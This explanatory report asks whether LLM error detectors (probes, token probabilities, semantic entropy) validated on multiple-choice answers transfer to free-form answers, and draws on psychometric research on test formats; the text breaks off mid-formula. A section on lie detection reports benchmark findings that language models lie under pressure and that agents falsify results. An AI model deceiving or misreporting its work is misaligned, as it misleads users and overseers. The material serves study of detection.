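# Do error detectors validated on multiple-choice answers work on free-form answers?

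## Error detectors, answer formats and three meanings of transfer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. An error detector gives each answer a score that is meant to be higher when the answer is wrong. With a good detector, a clinic or a law firm could accept most answers and send the doubtful ones to a person to check. Researchers often build and test detectors on multiple-choice questions, because a computer can grade a letter instantly and unambiguously, but the clinic and the law firm would use them on free-form answers. Whether a detector that does well on multiple-choice answers also does well on free-form ones depends on how it works and on which part of its performance has to carry over.

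The answer format is the form a reply must take. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, give a school science question that shows how formats differ. It asks what heat, light and sound are all forms of. In the multiple-choice version, the model picks from fuel, energy, matter and electricity. Only three wrong replies are possible, and a detector has to score their letters above the letter for energy, the correct answer.

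Without the four options, the same question calls for a free-form answer of a word or a phrase. The model can then write "waves", a tempting mistake that was not among the options. It can also write "energy", "types of energy" or "they are all energy", and a detector should not flag any of these three as an error.

Suppose a user asks a model to explain in a few paragraphs what heat, light and sound have in common. The long free-form answer correctly states that all three are forms of energy and that light is electromagnetic. But it also states that sound travels fastest through a vacuum and that James Joule measured the conversion of work into heat in the 1740s. Sound does not travel through a vacuum, and Joule did this work in the 1840s. Since most of the answer is right, a single score for all of it would be of little use. The detector needs to flag only the two errors.

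Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, handle this by scoring every token (a word or piece of a word) and grading entities such as names, dates and citations. The wrong date is the kind of error their method targets. The vacuum mistake contains no name or date, so the method could miss it, although Obeso and colleagues noticed that their detectors sometimes catch broader false claims too.

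### Where the scores come from

The cheapest detectors use token probability. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next one. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so the probability of that letter can serve directly as a confidence, and one minus the confidence as an error score. A phrase has several tokens, and multiplying their probabilities would punish long answers for being long. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives the usual fix, a geometric mean over the *m* tokens of the answer:

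$$\text{confidence} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln p_i\right)$$

A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets a confidence of 0.6.

Stated confidence is an even simpler method, in which the researcher asks the model to write down how sure it is. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version that uses a scale from 0 to 100. The method works on any model that accepts a prompt, even if the developer keeps the model's probabilities private.

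In a third method, the researcher gives the question and the proposed answer back to the model and asks whether the answer is true. The researcher ignores the model's written reply and calculates the confidence from the probabilities of "True" and "False", as P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

Measuring agreement among sampled answers takes more computation. The researcher asks the model the same question many times, and if seven replies out of ten are "energy", the confidence in "energy" is 0.7. Counting is trivial when the answers are letters, but with free text a person or another model has to decide which replies mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, a well-known score of this type, sorts the replies into clusters by meaning and measures how widely the model's probability spreads across them. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues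 (2024) drew ten replies per question for their version and noted that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of replies.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Obeso and colleagues use a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Its input comes from a layer about 95% of the way through the model. Kapoor and colleagues instead used a small neural network on the last layer. Training either probe leaves the language model unchanged, so the probe can only use information that the activations already hold in a usable form.

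Training the classifier together with the model's weights avoids this limit. This is commonly done with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to the model so that training can change the activations the classifier reads. Kapoor and colleagues trained their classifier this way on roughly 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets, with a penalty that kept the model's predictions close to the original. About a thousand graded answers were enough to beat the simpler scores.

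Computing a token probability, a stated confidence, a true/false score or an agreement rate requires no graded answers. Probes and LoRA classifiers are trained on graded answers, so they learn from whatever format those answers are in. They are therefore the detectors most likely to do worse when the format changes. Kapoor and colleagues, among others, have trained such classifiers on one format and run them on another.

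### Wrong answers and lies

Some detectors have a different target. A lie detector, in the sense used here, is a score meant to be higher when the model says something it represents as false or intends to mislead, whether or not the answer is wrong. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. An inaccuracy is a false belief. The two can come apart in both directions, as the science question shows:

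| What the model believes | What it answers | Error | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | "Energy" | No | No |
| Matter | "Matter", in good faith | Yes | No |
| Energy | "Matter", to mislead a pupil | Yes | Yes |
| Matter | "Energy", to mislead a pupil | No | Yes |

The last row matters for grading a detector, even though it looks contrived because the model tells the truth by accident. An error detector should not flag the answer in that row, but a lie detector should.

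Filling in the first column requires a working definition of "belief". Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. For each proposition, they wrote one prompt that pressures the model to say something false, asked about the same proposition neutrally three times, and compared the replies. None of the models in their main comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

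The study tested models from early 2025 and earlier, and it used prompts designed to supply the intent to mislead without separately checking for that intent. Still, accuracy and honesty differ enough that success at catching factual mistakes is poor evidence of success at catching lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) similarly criticizes older honesty benchmarks for often confusing lack of knowledge with active deception. Lies are also harder to label than factual mistakes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) observes that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true.

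### Four numbers from ten answers

In this invented example, a detector gives each of ten answers a score that is meant to be the probability that the answer is wrong. A grader has marked four of the answers wrong.

| Answer | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | wrong |
| 2 | 0.8 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.7 | right |
| 4 | 0.6 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.5 | right |
| 6 | 0.4 | right |
| 7 | 0.3 | wrong |
| 8 | 0.2 | right |
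| 9 | 0.1 | right |
| 10 | 0.1 | right |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector scores a random wrong answer higher than a random right one. For example, four wrong and six right answers make 24 pairs. If the wrong answer scores higher in 20 of them, the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. For a lie detector, AUROC compares dishonest answers with honest ones in the same way.

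The detector flags an answer when its score is above a chosen operating threshold. At a threshold of 0.55, it flags answers 1 to 4. Recall is the share of wrong answers it flags, which is three out of four, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of right answers it flags, which is one out of six, or 17%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive, but the detector also misses one more wrong answer, so recall drops to 50%.

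Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its answers that are wrong:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\,\text{average score}_b - \text{share wrong}_b\,\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers and *n_b* the number in bin *b*. Two bins are enough for ten answers. The four scores above 0.5 average 0.75, and three of those answers are wrong, so the gap is zero. The other six scores average 0.27, and one of those answers is wrong, a fraction of 0.17, so the gap is 0.10. Weighting each gap by the share of answers in its bin gives an ECE of 0.06. Real studies use more bins and far more answers.

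A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns caused a false alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 18.9%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would tolerate, but someone who monitors thousands of turns a day cares mostly about those that cause few false alarms.

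### Ranking, calibration and threshold transfer

"The detector transfers" can mean three things. Ranking transfer means that the detector scores wrong answers above correct ones about as reliably in the new format as in the old one, so its AUROC stays about the same. Calibration transfer means that the scores still match the error rates, so that, for example, about 70% of answers scored 0.7 are wrong. Threshold transfer means that the old cut-off still gives about the same recall and false positive rate.

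The three meanings of transfer can diverge widely in the ten-answer example. Suppose every score is halved in the new format. The order of the scores does not change, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But the highest score is now 0.45, so a threshold of 0.55 flags no answers and recall falls from 75% to zero. The average score is 0.23 while 40% of the answers are wrong, so the ECE is 0.17. Doubling the scores would restore the original results, but the operator would need some graded answers in the new format to discover this.

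A detector can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out mistakes. If it gives each of the ten answers a score of 0.4, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.5. If instead the original scores above 0.55 all rose to 0.99, the detector would still flag the same four answers, but its probabilities would be badly overstated.

Such failures can occur without a change of format. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) fitted calibration corrections on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and applied them to the harder GSMHard. This improved calibration, but corrections fitted on GSMHard and applied to GSM8K generally made it worse. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) chose thresholds on one question-answering dataset and applied them unchanged to three others, across 96 combinations of datasets, models and grading methods. The best score averaged 69% balanced accuracy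 (the mean of recall and the share of right answers not flagged), where guessing gives 50%. The average ranged from 62% to 75% depending on which dataset supplied the threshold and which received it. A change of format comes on top of this variation.

If a detector does well on a multiple-choice science quiz and badly on generated biographies, the cause may not be the format, because the topic, difficulty and length also changed. Stem-equivalent items isolate the effect of format by presenting the same question in two formats. (The stem is the part of a multiple-choice question before the options.) The term comes from educational testing, where researchers have long studied how format affects people's performance. In *Differences in Strategies Used to Solve Stem-Equivalent ... Items*, Bennett, Berger and colleagues (1996) gave people word problems from an American college entrance exam with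 and without options.

Language-model researchers have built similar pairs. Kapoor and colleagues removed the options from MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects, and had another model grade the free-form answers. *UNCLE* (2025) links about 4,000 questions that call for long answers with more than 20,000 short question-answer pairs. Some stems can't be converted, since "Which of these best describes..." makes no sense without the list. Even when a question works in both formats, the model may answer it differently. It may pick "energy" from the list but write "waves" without it, so the detector is tested on a different set of mistakes in each format.

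### Why validation leans on multiple choice

Multiple choice is attractive mainly because it is easy to grade. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. A free-form question usually has many correct answers, because the same answer can be worded in different ways, and the grader must decide whether a reply is one of them. A multiple-choice question lists only one correct option, so grading is fast, objective and easy to automate. This is useful for detector studies, which need thousands of right-or-wrong labels.

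The labels are only as accurate as the answer key, and answer keys contain errors. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found questions with more than one correct option in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU for which a language model wrote extra options meant to be wrong.

Labels for long free-form answers are much less accurate. Obeso and colleagues had a strong language model search the web to check each entity in a reply. When they planted 904 known errors in passages from Wikipedia, this grader found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities they had left unchanged. These are errors in the labels, separate from any errors a detector makes.

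Cost is now a weaker reason to choose multiple choice over short free answers. Chandak and colleagues have a second model check only whether each reply matches a reference answer, and they find that running a benchmark this way costs no more than multiple choice. Habit may explain some of the continued use of multiple choice. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) describes current methods as validated mostly on short answers, a category that includes short free answers as well as multiple-choice letters, and calls long responses under-explored.

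Balepur and colleagues report that multiple choice makes up 32% of the tasks in HELM, a broad academic test suite, 71% of those in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, and 79% of those on the OpenLLM leaderboard, for which they cite a 2024 source. Their HELM figure relies on *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), whose analysis mainly used version 0.2.2 of the suite. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from conference papers published from 2018 to 2024 and found that 40.0% used multiple choice at least in part, compared with 46.4% for free response. Multiple choice seems more common in the well-known suites than in the research literature as a whole. These figures describe tests of language models, so they are only indirect evidence of how researchers test detectors.

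Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *The Shifted and The Overlooked* that almost all the queries in ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, asked for free-form text. Using their classification, Balepur and colleagues estimate that 7.2% of the queries ask the model to evaluate or compare things, which is the everyday request most similar to multiple choice. ShareGPT is not a random sample, because users chose which conversations to upload.

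Balepur and colleagues also cite a figure of 6.3% for factual questions, from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). That figure is based on 1,000 conversations sampled from a free chatbot service that ran between April 2023 and May 2024, and it is probably out of date. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used a representative sample and usage data up to July 2025, found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. It sorted conversations by topic, not by the form of the reply, so its results can't be used to update the 7.2%. They do suggest that requests for facts make up much more than 6.3% of ordinary use.

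## Do multiple-choice and free-response tests measure the same ability?

Long before language models existed, schools had to choose between answers that are easy to grade and answers in the examinee's own words. Robert Yerkes, an American psychologist, ran the first large multiple-choice tests on army recruits during the First World War. Critics have long objected that picking an answer from a list is easier than producing one. If they are right, the two kinds of test measure different abilities, and a multiple-choice score poorly predicts how the same person would do without the list.

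*Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice* (Goecke, Staab and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between the two formats with the question "What is the capital of Sweden?" A person who sees four cities only has to recognize Stockholm. Without the list, they have to search memory for candidates and choose one. Some memory researchers hold that recognition and recall are fundamentally different processes. If so, people who are good at one might not be good at the other.

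Removing the answer options from a test can make the questions harder for everyone, which lowers the average score. It can also change how examinees rank relative to each other. Testers treat only a change in ranking as evidence that the two formats measure different abilities. For a detector, such a change would be a failure of ranking transfer.

### Correcting correlations for unreliable tests

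One way to compare how the two tests rank people is to give the same people both tests and correlate their scores. A correlation of 1 means that the scores fall exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Even two tests of the same ability correlate below 1, because every score contains some chance error, such as from a lucky guess, a misread question or a strict grader. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that does not come from such errors. Two equivalent versions of a test with a reliability of 0.8 would correlate at about 0.8.

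Testers therefore divide the observed correlation by the highest value that the two reliabilities allow:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

Here *r_xy* is the observed correlation between the tests, and *r_xx* and *r_yy* are their reliabilities. Suppose that a multiple-choice test with a reliability of 0.85 and a free-response test with a reliability of 0.75 correlate at 0.75. The square root of the product of the reliabilities is about 0.80. Dividing 0.75 by this gives a corrected, or disattenuated, correlation of about 0.94.

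The correction makes a large difference for free-response tests, which are often less reliable because people have to grade them. *An Investigation of Item Type in a Standards-Based Assessment* (Hollingworth, Beard and Proctor, 2007) cites a finding from the Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, that the multiple-choice part correlated more strongly with the free-response part than the free-response part did with itself. *Reliability and Validity of PIRLS and TIMSS* (Schult and Sparfeldt, 2016) cites an estimate, from a study of the chemistry exam, that an average student would need about 20 times as much examination time to provide the same information through an essay as through multiple-choice questions. Without a correction, that much noise would make the two formats appear to measure different abilities.

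The corrected correlation depends on accurate estimates of the tests' reliabilities. If the two reliabilities in the example were 0.75 and 0.65, the same observed correlation would give a corrected value of 1.07, which is impossible for a true correlation. *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* treats values above 1 as a sign that the measurement error is not random, and recommends reporting them as 1.0. The correction also doesn't make the tests less noisy, so a school that replaced one format with the other would see as many changes in students' ranks as the uncorrected correlation implies.

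How many changes is that? If the scores follow a bell curve, the correlation determines how often two tests will disagree about which of two randomly chosen examinees is better:

| Correlation | Variation the tests share | Pairs of examinees in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 45% | 27% |
| 0.85 | 72% | 18% |
| 0.92 | 85% | 13% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 0% |

These are correlations across people, and a high one does not mean that a person gets the same questions wrong in both formats.

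### Rodriguez's 56 correlations

The first three correlations in the table come from Michael Rodriguez's 2003 summary of this research, the most influential one. Rodriguez found 67 studies of the two formats and pooled 56 correlations from those that reported them. The average before any correction was 0.67 (Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner, 2023, *Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results*). Taken at face value, that is a fairly weak relationship between two tests meant to measure the same thing.

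The corrected averages are much higher. *Should essays and other “open-ended”-type questions retain a place*, a 2014 review of written exams in clinical medicine, reports 0.92 for the 21 comparisons that used stem-equivalent items and 0.85 for the 35 that did not, for a weighted average of 0.88. Dividing the uncorrected average of 0.67 by 0.88 gives 0.76, so the typical pair of tests must have had reliabilities of roughly that size. Most of the apparent disagreement between the formats was measurement error.

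The 0.92 correlation is the better estimate of the effect of format, because the tests in those comparisons differed only in whether they gave answer options. When the stems also differ, the tests may cover different topics or require different skills, which would keep even two multiple-choice tests from correlating perfectly.

Later papers sometimes round up the stem-equivalent average of 0.92. Schult and Sparfeldt describe it as close to 1, and Goecke and colleagues describe it as almost reaching 1. But at 0.92, the two formats would still rank about one in eight pairs of examinees in opposite orders, even with perfectly reliable tests. Saying that the formats measure the same ability is therefore slightly too strong, though it is fair to say that they measure nearly the same ability.

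In a 2002 book chapter quoted by Hollingworth and colleagues, Rodriguez wrote that the two formats measure the same thinking "if we write them to do so." Adding four options to a free-response question produces a question that mostly measures what the original did, but an examiner who chooses the free-response format in order to ask for an argument or a plan is usually measuring a different ability.

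The newest broad synthesis, by Breuer and colleagues, covers 102 studies and 392 effect sizes. Its average correlation is 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.76), the same as Rodriguez's uncorrected figure. The match is slightly weaker evidence than it looks because the two reviews probably share many studies, but it suggests that two more decades of research have not overturned the result.

Breuer and colleagues also pooled the differences in average score, which Rodriguez had left out. People scored about 0.65 standard deviations higher when given answer options. That would move an average examinee from the 50th percentile of free-response scores to about the 74th. Part of the gain comes from lucky guesses, which examiners can correct for. An earlier review of 37 studies of reading and listening tests found the same difference. So options make a test considerably easier, but they change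 how examinees rank much less than the raw correlations suggest.

### One factor or two

Factor analysis uses scores on separate questions or subtests instead of correlating total scores. A factor is an unobserved ability assumed to explain why people who do well on one question tend to do well on others. In a one-factor model, every question depends on the same ability plus some error of its own. In a two-factor model, the multiple-choice questions depend on one ability and the free-response questions on another, and the two abilities have a correlation of *φ* (phi). If *φ* is 1, the second factor is redundant.

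Suppose that every question correlates at 0.7 with its own factor. Two questions in the same format should then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and two questions in different formats at 0.49 × *φ*. If *φ* is 0.8, the correlation between formats is 0.39, a visible drop. If *φ* is 0.95, it is 0.47, and the gap of 0.02 is easy to miss because the standard error of a single correlation is about 0.05 with 200 examinees. The models pool many pairs of questions, which helps, but a small study that finds one factor may still have had too few examinees to detect the second.

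Traub and Fisher (1977), in *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, put two sets of mathematical reasoning questions and two sets of verbal comprehension questions each into three formats: free response, ordinary multiple choice, and a variant in which the examinee crosses out the options that seem wrong. They gave the resulting 12 tests to 199 eighth-graders. They counted formats as equivalent if they measured the same attribute, even if they differed in difficulty scale and amount of measurement error.

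In mathematics, all three formats passed, but in verbal comprehension the free-response version differed from both multiple-choice versions. The factor analysis produced two major factors, mathematical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and three minor ones, only one of which looked even weakly like a format factor. Traub and Fisher had also tested the pupils' recall, recognition, willingness to take risks and ability to follow directions, hoping to explain any differences between the formats. None of these measures correlated with the minor factors as they had expected, so the verbal difference remained unexplained.

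Bennett, Rock and Wang (1991), in *Equivalence of Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items*, studied the Advanced Placement exam in computer science. They split the examinees into two random halves and fitted factor models to each. A single factor gave the most economical fit in both halves. One of their explanations is that the two kinds of question call for overlapping mental processes. Another is that the students had taken only a year-long course, which gave separate skills little chance to develop. If the second explanation is right, the two formats might well measure different abilities in experienced programmers, some of whom read code better than they write it.

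Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1994) examined this question in two tests, also with Advanced Placement data, in *Are Tests Comprising Both Multiple-Choice and Free-Response Items Necessarily Less Unidimensional*. Schult and Sparfeldt list their study and Bennett, Rock and Wang's among those in which one factor tended to fit better than two. Bridgeman (1992) reached a similar conclusion for the quantitative section of the GRE, an American graduate school admission exam, where results with and without answer options looked much alike.

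Those studies mostly compare similar questions in two formats, but Hollingworth and colleagues deliberately used free-response questions, written for a field test in Ohio, that would be hard to set as multiple choice. For example, third-graders read a story and a factual text about squirrels and filled in a Venn diagram comparing the two. The analysis covered 3,918 pupils in grades 3 to 8. In reading, the estimated correlation between the multiple-choice and free-response factors ranged from 0.95 to 1.01, and it differed significantly from 1 only in grade 6, where it was 0.96.

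This appears to be stronger evidence than any stem-equivalent comparison, because the formats agreed even where the questions were different. But each test had only 5 to 8 free-response questions, and some tests were very unreliable. One mathematics section had a reliability of 0.32. In three of the six grades, the mathematics questions in one of the two formats did not fit a single factor, so Hollingworth and colleagues could not compare the formats in mathematics for those grades. They describe their support for a shared ability as mixed.

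Schult and Sparfeldt used two large international studies of fourth-graders. PIRLS 2006 tested reading and calibrated its questions on 119,413 children in 26 countries. TIMSS 2007 tested mathematics and used 160,922 children in 36 countries. Schult and Sparfeldt built separate scales for each question format and, for the German children, compared each scale with school grades as an outside standard. If free-response questions measured a part of reading or mathematics that multiple-choice questions miss, and if teachers value that part, the free-response scale should predict grades better.

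Multiple-choice and free-response scores correlated about equally with grades, at about 0.5 in both reading and mathematics. The correlations differed by 0.01 in reading and 0.02 in mathematics, where the multiple-choice correlation was higher. The reading result is notable because the two scales had different mixes of questions. Of the questions that required children to interpret and integrate ideas, 28 were free-response and only 6 were multiple-choice.

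The formats did differ in which children they measured more precisely. In reading, multiple-choice questions gave more precise scores for children near the average, while free-response questions gave more precise scores for the very weak and the very strong. Schult and Sparfeldt suspect this is because the tests had too few very easy and very hard multiple-choice questions.

The designers of such tests want all the questions to fit one scale, and after a trial run they often drop the ones that do not. A free-response question that measured something unusual would probably be dropped. Schult and Sparfeldt acknowledge that this selection weakens format effects and call their estimate of the difference a lower bound.

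This problem affects experiments less when they keep the stem fixed and vary the format at random. Schult and Sparfeldt cite two such experiments from 2011, one on language and one on an economics syllabus, and neither needed a separate factor for format. Results were less consistent in other factor studies they cite. One from 2012 found correlations of at least 0.94 between the format factors, while another from the same year found correlations from 0.74 to 0.94.

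A recent replication by Goecke and colleagues tested factual knowledge. In their first study, they asked 72 questions from fields such as physics, law, music and nutrition. Each question had a multiple-choice version, an open version and an open version with a hint, such as the first letter of the answer. They ran the test online and kept 142 participants after removing 36 who admitted using forbidden aids and others who had answered carelessly. The questions were clearly harder without options, although the size of the effect varied somewhat from question to question. In a second study, they compared statistical models of the scores and concluded that the format did not affect which ability the questions measured.

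This case favors agreement about as strongly as any design could, because the stems are identical and each has one short correct answer. It also resembles the factual quizzes researchers often give to language models.

### Cueing by the options

Medical schools have been less willing to accept that the format is harmless. Many of their exams use single-best-answer questions, in which the student reads about a patient and picks the best of several diagnoses or treatments, but a doctor with a real patient has no such list. *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions* (2023) defines cueing as answering from hints in the question or the options rather than from knowledge of the content. For example, a student who reads about sudden, tearing chest pain may not think of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, but may recognize it at once in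 a list.

The proposed remedy is the very-short-answer question, which keeps the clinical story but has the student type an answer of one to four words. Sam, Hameed and colleagues (2016), in *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions*, tested 266 medical students on the same material in both formats. The students did better on all fifteen questions when they were given answer options. Sam and colleagues regard very short answers as the better test of knowledge because they are closer to what doctors have to do.

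Their result shows that the answer options help students, but not whether they help some more than others. Cueing that gave every student about the same boost would make the exam easier without changing the ranking. But if cueing mainly helps students who are skilled at taking tests, a weaker doctor can rank above a better one.

Other comparisons in medicine suggest that the ranking changes little between formats. *Should essays and other “open-ended”-type questions retain a place* describes several in which the two formats correlated strongly. In one, researchers compared multiple-choice questions with written patient management problems, which are much more elaborate than a typed diagnosis. Both seemed to measure the same aspects of clinical competence, and multiple choice did so more efficiently and reliably.

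One reason may be that using cues also takes ability. Goecke and colleagues cite research in which people worked out multiple-choice answers without seeing the questions. Success seemed to depend on working memory and prior knowledge. People who know more about a subject are also better at spotting which option looks out of place, so cueing may raise strong students' scores as well as everyone else's.

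Still, answer options allow factors that have little to do with knowledge to affect scores. Breuer and colleagues cite studies in which risk-tolerant people guessed more often, while more cautious people left questions blank. Men tend to guess more than women, and in several studies they did better than women on multiple-choice tests but about equally well on open-ended ones. A review of sex differences by format found that most gaps were small or absent, but women scored 0.25 to 0.30 standard deviations higher than men on open-ended language tests.

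The debate continues in medical education. *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education* (Sher, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) describes multiple choice as the field's most widely used written format and cueing as the reason to doubt it.

### Longer answers and open-ended problems

Free-response answers range from a single word to an essay, and Goecke and colleagues suggest treating the formats as a continuum with multiple choice at one end. Free-response scores tend to agree less with multiple-choice scores as the format moves further from that end. Breuer and colleagues found signs of closer agreement when the question stems were identical, the free answers were short and the stakes were low. In a high-stakes exam, anxiety and motivation can affect scores more, and they may not affect both formats equally.

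Free-response scores also depend on willingness to write. In the Ohio test, up to 32% of third-graders left a free-response reading question blank, while no multiple-choice question had more than 1% of its answers missing. A blank may mean that a child did not know the answer or did not feel like writing one, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

The evidence on reading is mixed. Many studies find a single factor behind both formats, and Ross Traub, who reviewed nine studies in 1993, thought the two formats probably measured similar abilities in reading comprehension and quantitative subjects. But Traub and Fisher's earlier verbal test failed the equivalence check. A study of ninth-graders that Schult and Sparfeldt cite found a general reading ability behind all the questions and an additional factor behind those that required a written answer.

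The case that the two formats measure different abilities is stronger for writing. In his review, Traub cautiously concluded that they measured slightly different things in writing and word knowledge. Examinees can pick the grammatical sentence out of four on a multiple-choice test without ever having to decide what to say or put it in order. Hollingworth and colleagues cite Ackerman and Smith's argument that essay scores are more valid measures of writing ability than multiple-choice scores.

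Some of the evidence that essays measure a different ability is weaker than it looks. Goecke and colleagues cite a finding that multiple-choice scores explained only 50% of the variation in scores on essay-like questions. That is a correlation of about 0.71, slightly higher than Rodriguez's average before correction. Since essay grades are often unreliable, noise could account for much of the unexplained half. Goecke and colleagues also cite a study that found no relationship between the formats, which would be much harder to explain by noise.

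The best-known contrary case is a test called Formulating Hypotheses, in which the examinee reads the result of a research study and proposes hypotheses that might explain it. Ward, Frederiksen and Carlson (1980), in *Construct Validity of Free-Response and Machine-Scorable Forms of a Test*, compared this version with a machine-scorable one, in which the examinee chose from a list of hypotheses. They concluded that the two versions involved different cognitive processes and measured different qualities.

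This is plausible because the task is unlike "What is the capital of Sweden?" Several hypotheses may be reasonable, nobody tells the examinee how many to look for, and a good answer may be one the examiner had not thought of. Psychologists call such problems ill-structured. Much of the work is coming up with candidates and deciding when to stop. When the test lists the options, the examinee only has to judge them, and a person can be good at that without having many ideas of their own.

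## What equal test scores imply about spotting single errors

The research on human examinees seems to offer a shortcut to anyone who has checked a detector only on multiple-choice answers. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Multiple-choice and free-response tests put people in nearly the same order.
2. So both formats measure the same ability.
3. So a signal that picks out mistakes in one format will also pick them out in the other.

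There is good evidence that the two formats rank people in a similar order, at least for stem-equivalent questions, where Rodriguez's corrected correlation was 0.92. It is also reasonable to infer a shared ability, if "ability" just means whatever makes some people score higher than others. But a shared ability doesn't imply a shared signal for detecting errors. The correlations compare people's total scores, while a detector has to compare one answerer's individual answers, and a total doesn't show which of those are wrong.

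A pattern found by comparing people often doesn't hold within one person. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but a typist who speeds up makes more mistakes.

### Identical rankings, different mistakes

In this invented example, five people answer the same ten questions twice, once with answer options and once without.

| Examinee | Questions missed with options | Questions missed without options | Score in each format |
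|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| B | 1, 6 | 4, 9 | 8 |
| C | 2, 5, 10 | 1, 7, 8 | 7 |
| D | 3, 4, 7, 9 | 2, 5, 6, 10 | 6 |
| E | 1, 2, 6, 8, 10 | 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 | 5 |

Nobody misses the same question in both formats. The total scores still correlate perfectly and have the same average, so the formats would look equivalent in any comparison of totals.

Suppose that a detector flags all 15 wrong answers on the multiple-choice test and nothing else. If its flags depend only on the person and the question, it flags the same 15 questions when the answer options are removed. The 15 wrong free-response answers are on other questions, so the detector misses all of them and flags 15 of the 35 right answers. Its AUROC falls from 1 to 0.29 (counting ties as half), which is worse than guessing.

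Even when two formats measure exactly the same ability, a person may miss mostly different questions in each. Suppose someone has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly in either format, and each answer is independent of the others. On a 100-question test, this person will miss about 30 questions in each format but only about 9 in both. Real mistakes overlap more than this. For example, a person who has never heard of Stockholm will probably miss a question about Sweden's capital in either format.

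Correcting a correlation for unreliability makes it even less informative about single answers. The correction removes whatever does not carry over to an equivalent set of questions, such as a memory lapse on question 8 or a misreading of question 4. Testers treat these mistakes as noise when measuring how much someone knows, but they are the ones a detector's user wants to find.

A detector could still work in the new format. If all five examinees felt unsure about exactly the questions they were about to miss, their confidence would be a perfect detector in both formats, even though they made completely different mistakes in each. It could work equally well if the two formats ranked the examinees in opposite orders. We therefore can't tell from the correlation between formats whether a detector will work in the new one. With a single language model, there is only one examinee and so no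 ranking to preserve.

### Trait equivalence and the meaning of a score

Trait equivalence is testers' more careful version of the claim about a shared ability. In *Trait Equivalence as Construct Validity of Score Interpretation Across Multiple Methods* (1991), a memorandum that became a book chapter in 1993, Messick argues that scores from two formats deserve the same interpretation only if the formats share enough convergent and discriminant properties. Roughly, scores in both formats should agree with other measures of the same trait, and neither should agree too closely with measures of something else. For example, a multiple-choice vocabulary test and a written one should both predict how well people read, and the written one shouldn't mostly reflect how fast they write.

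If the argument succeeds, a school can interpret 9 out of 10 on either test as a sign that the pupil knows a lot of geography. But it can't tell from that score whether the pupil's answer to question 8 is right. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, treats validity as a matter of degree that depends on what scores mean and whether they are a sound basis for action. Admitting a student and flagging an answer are different actions, so good evidence for using a score to do one may not support using it to do the other.

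Messick's memorandum also distinguishes a psychometric perspective on equivalence from a cognitive-experimental one. The correlations and factor models belong to the psychometric perspective. An error detector depends on how each answer was produced, so experiments on the thinking behind the answers are more directly relevant to it.

### The ladder of measurement invariance

Testers use the term measurement invariance for a series of increasingly strict conditions under which a test works the same way in two settings. The settings are usually two groups of people, such as speakers of different languages, but they can also be two formats. The usual model for the score *x* on a question is

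$$x = \tau + \lambda\theta + \varepsilon$$

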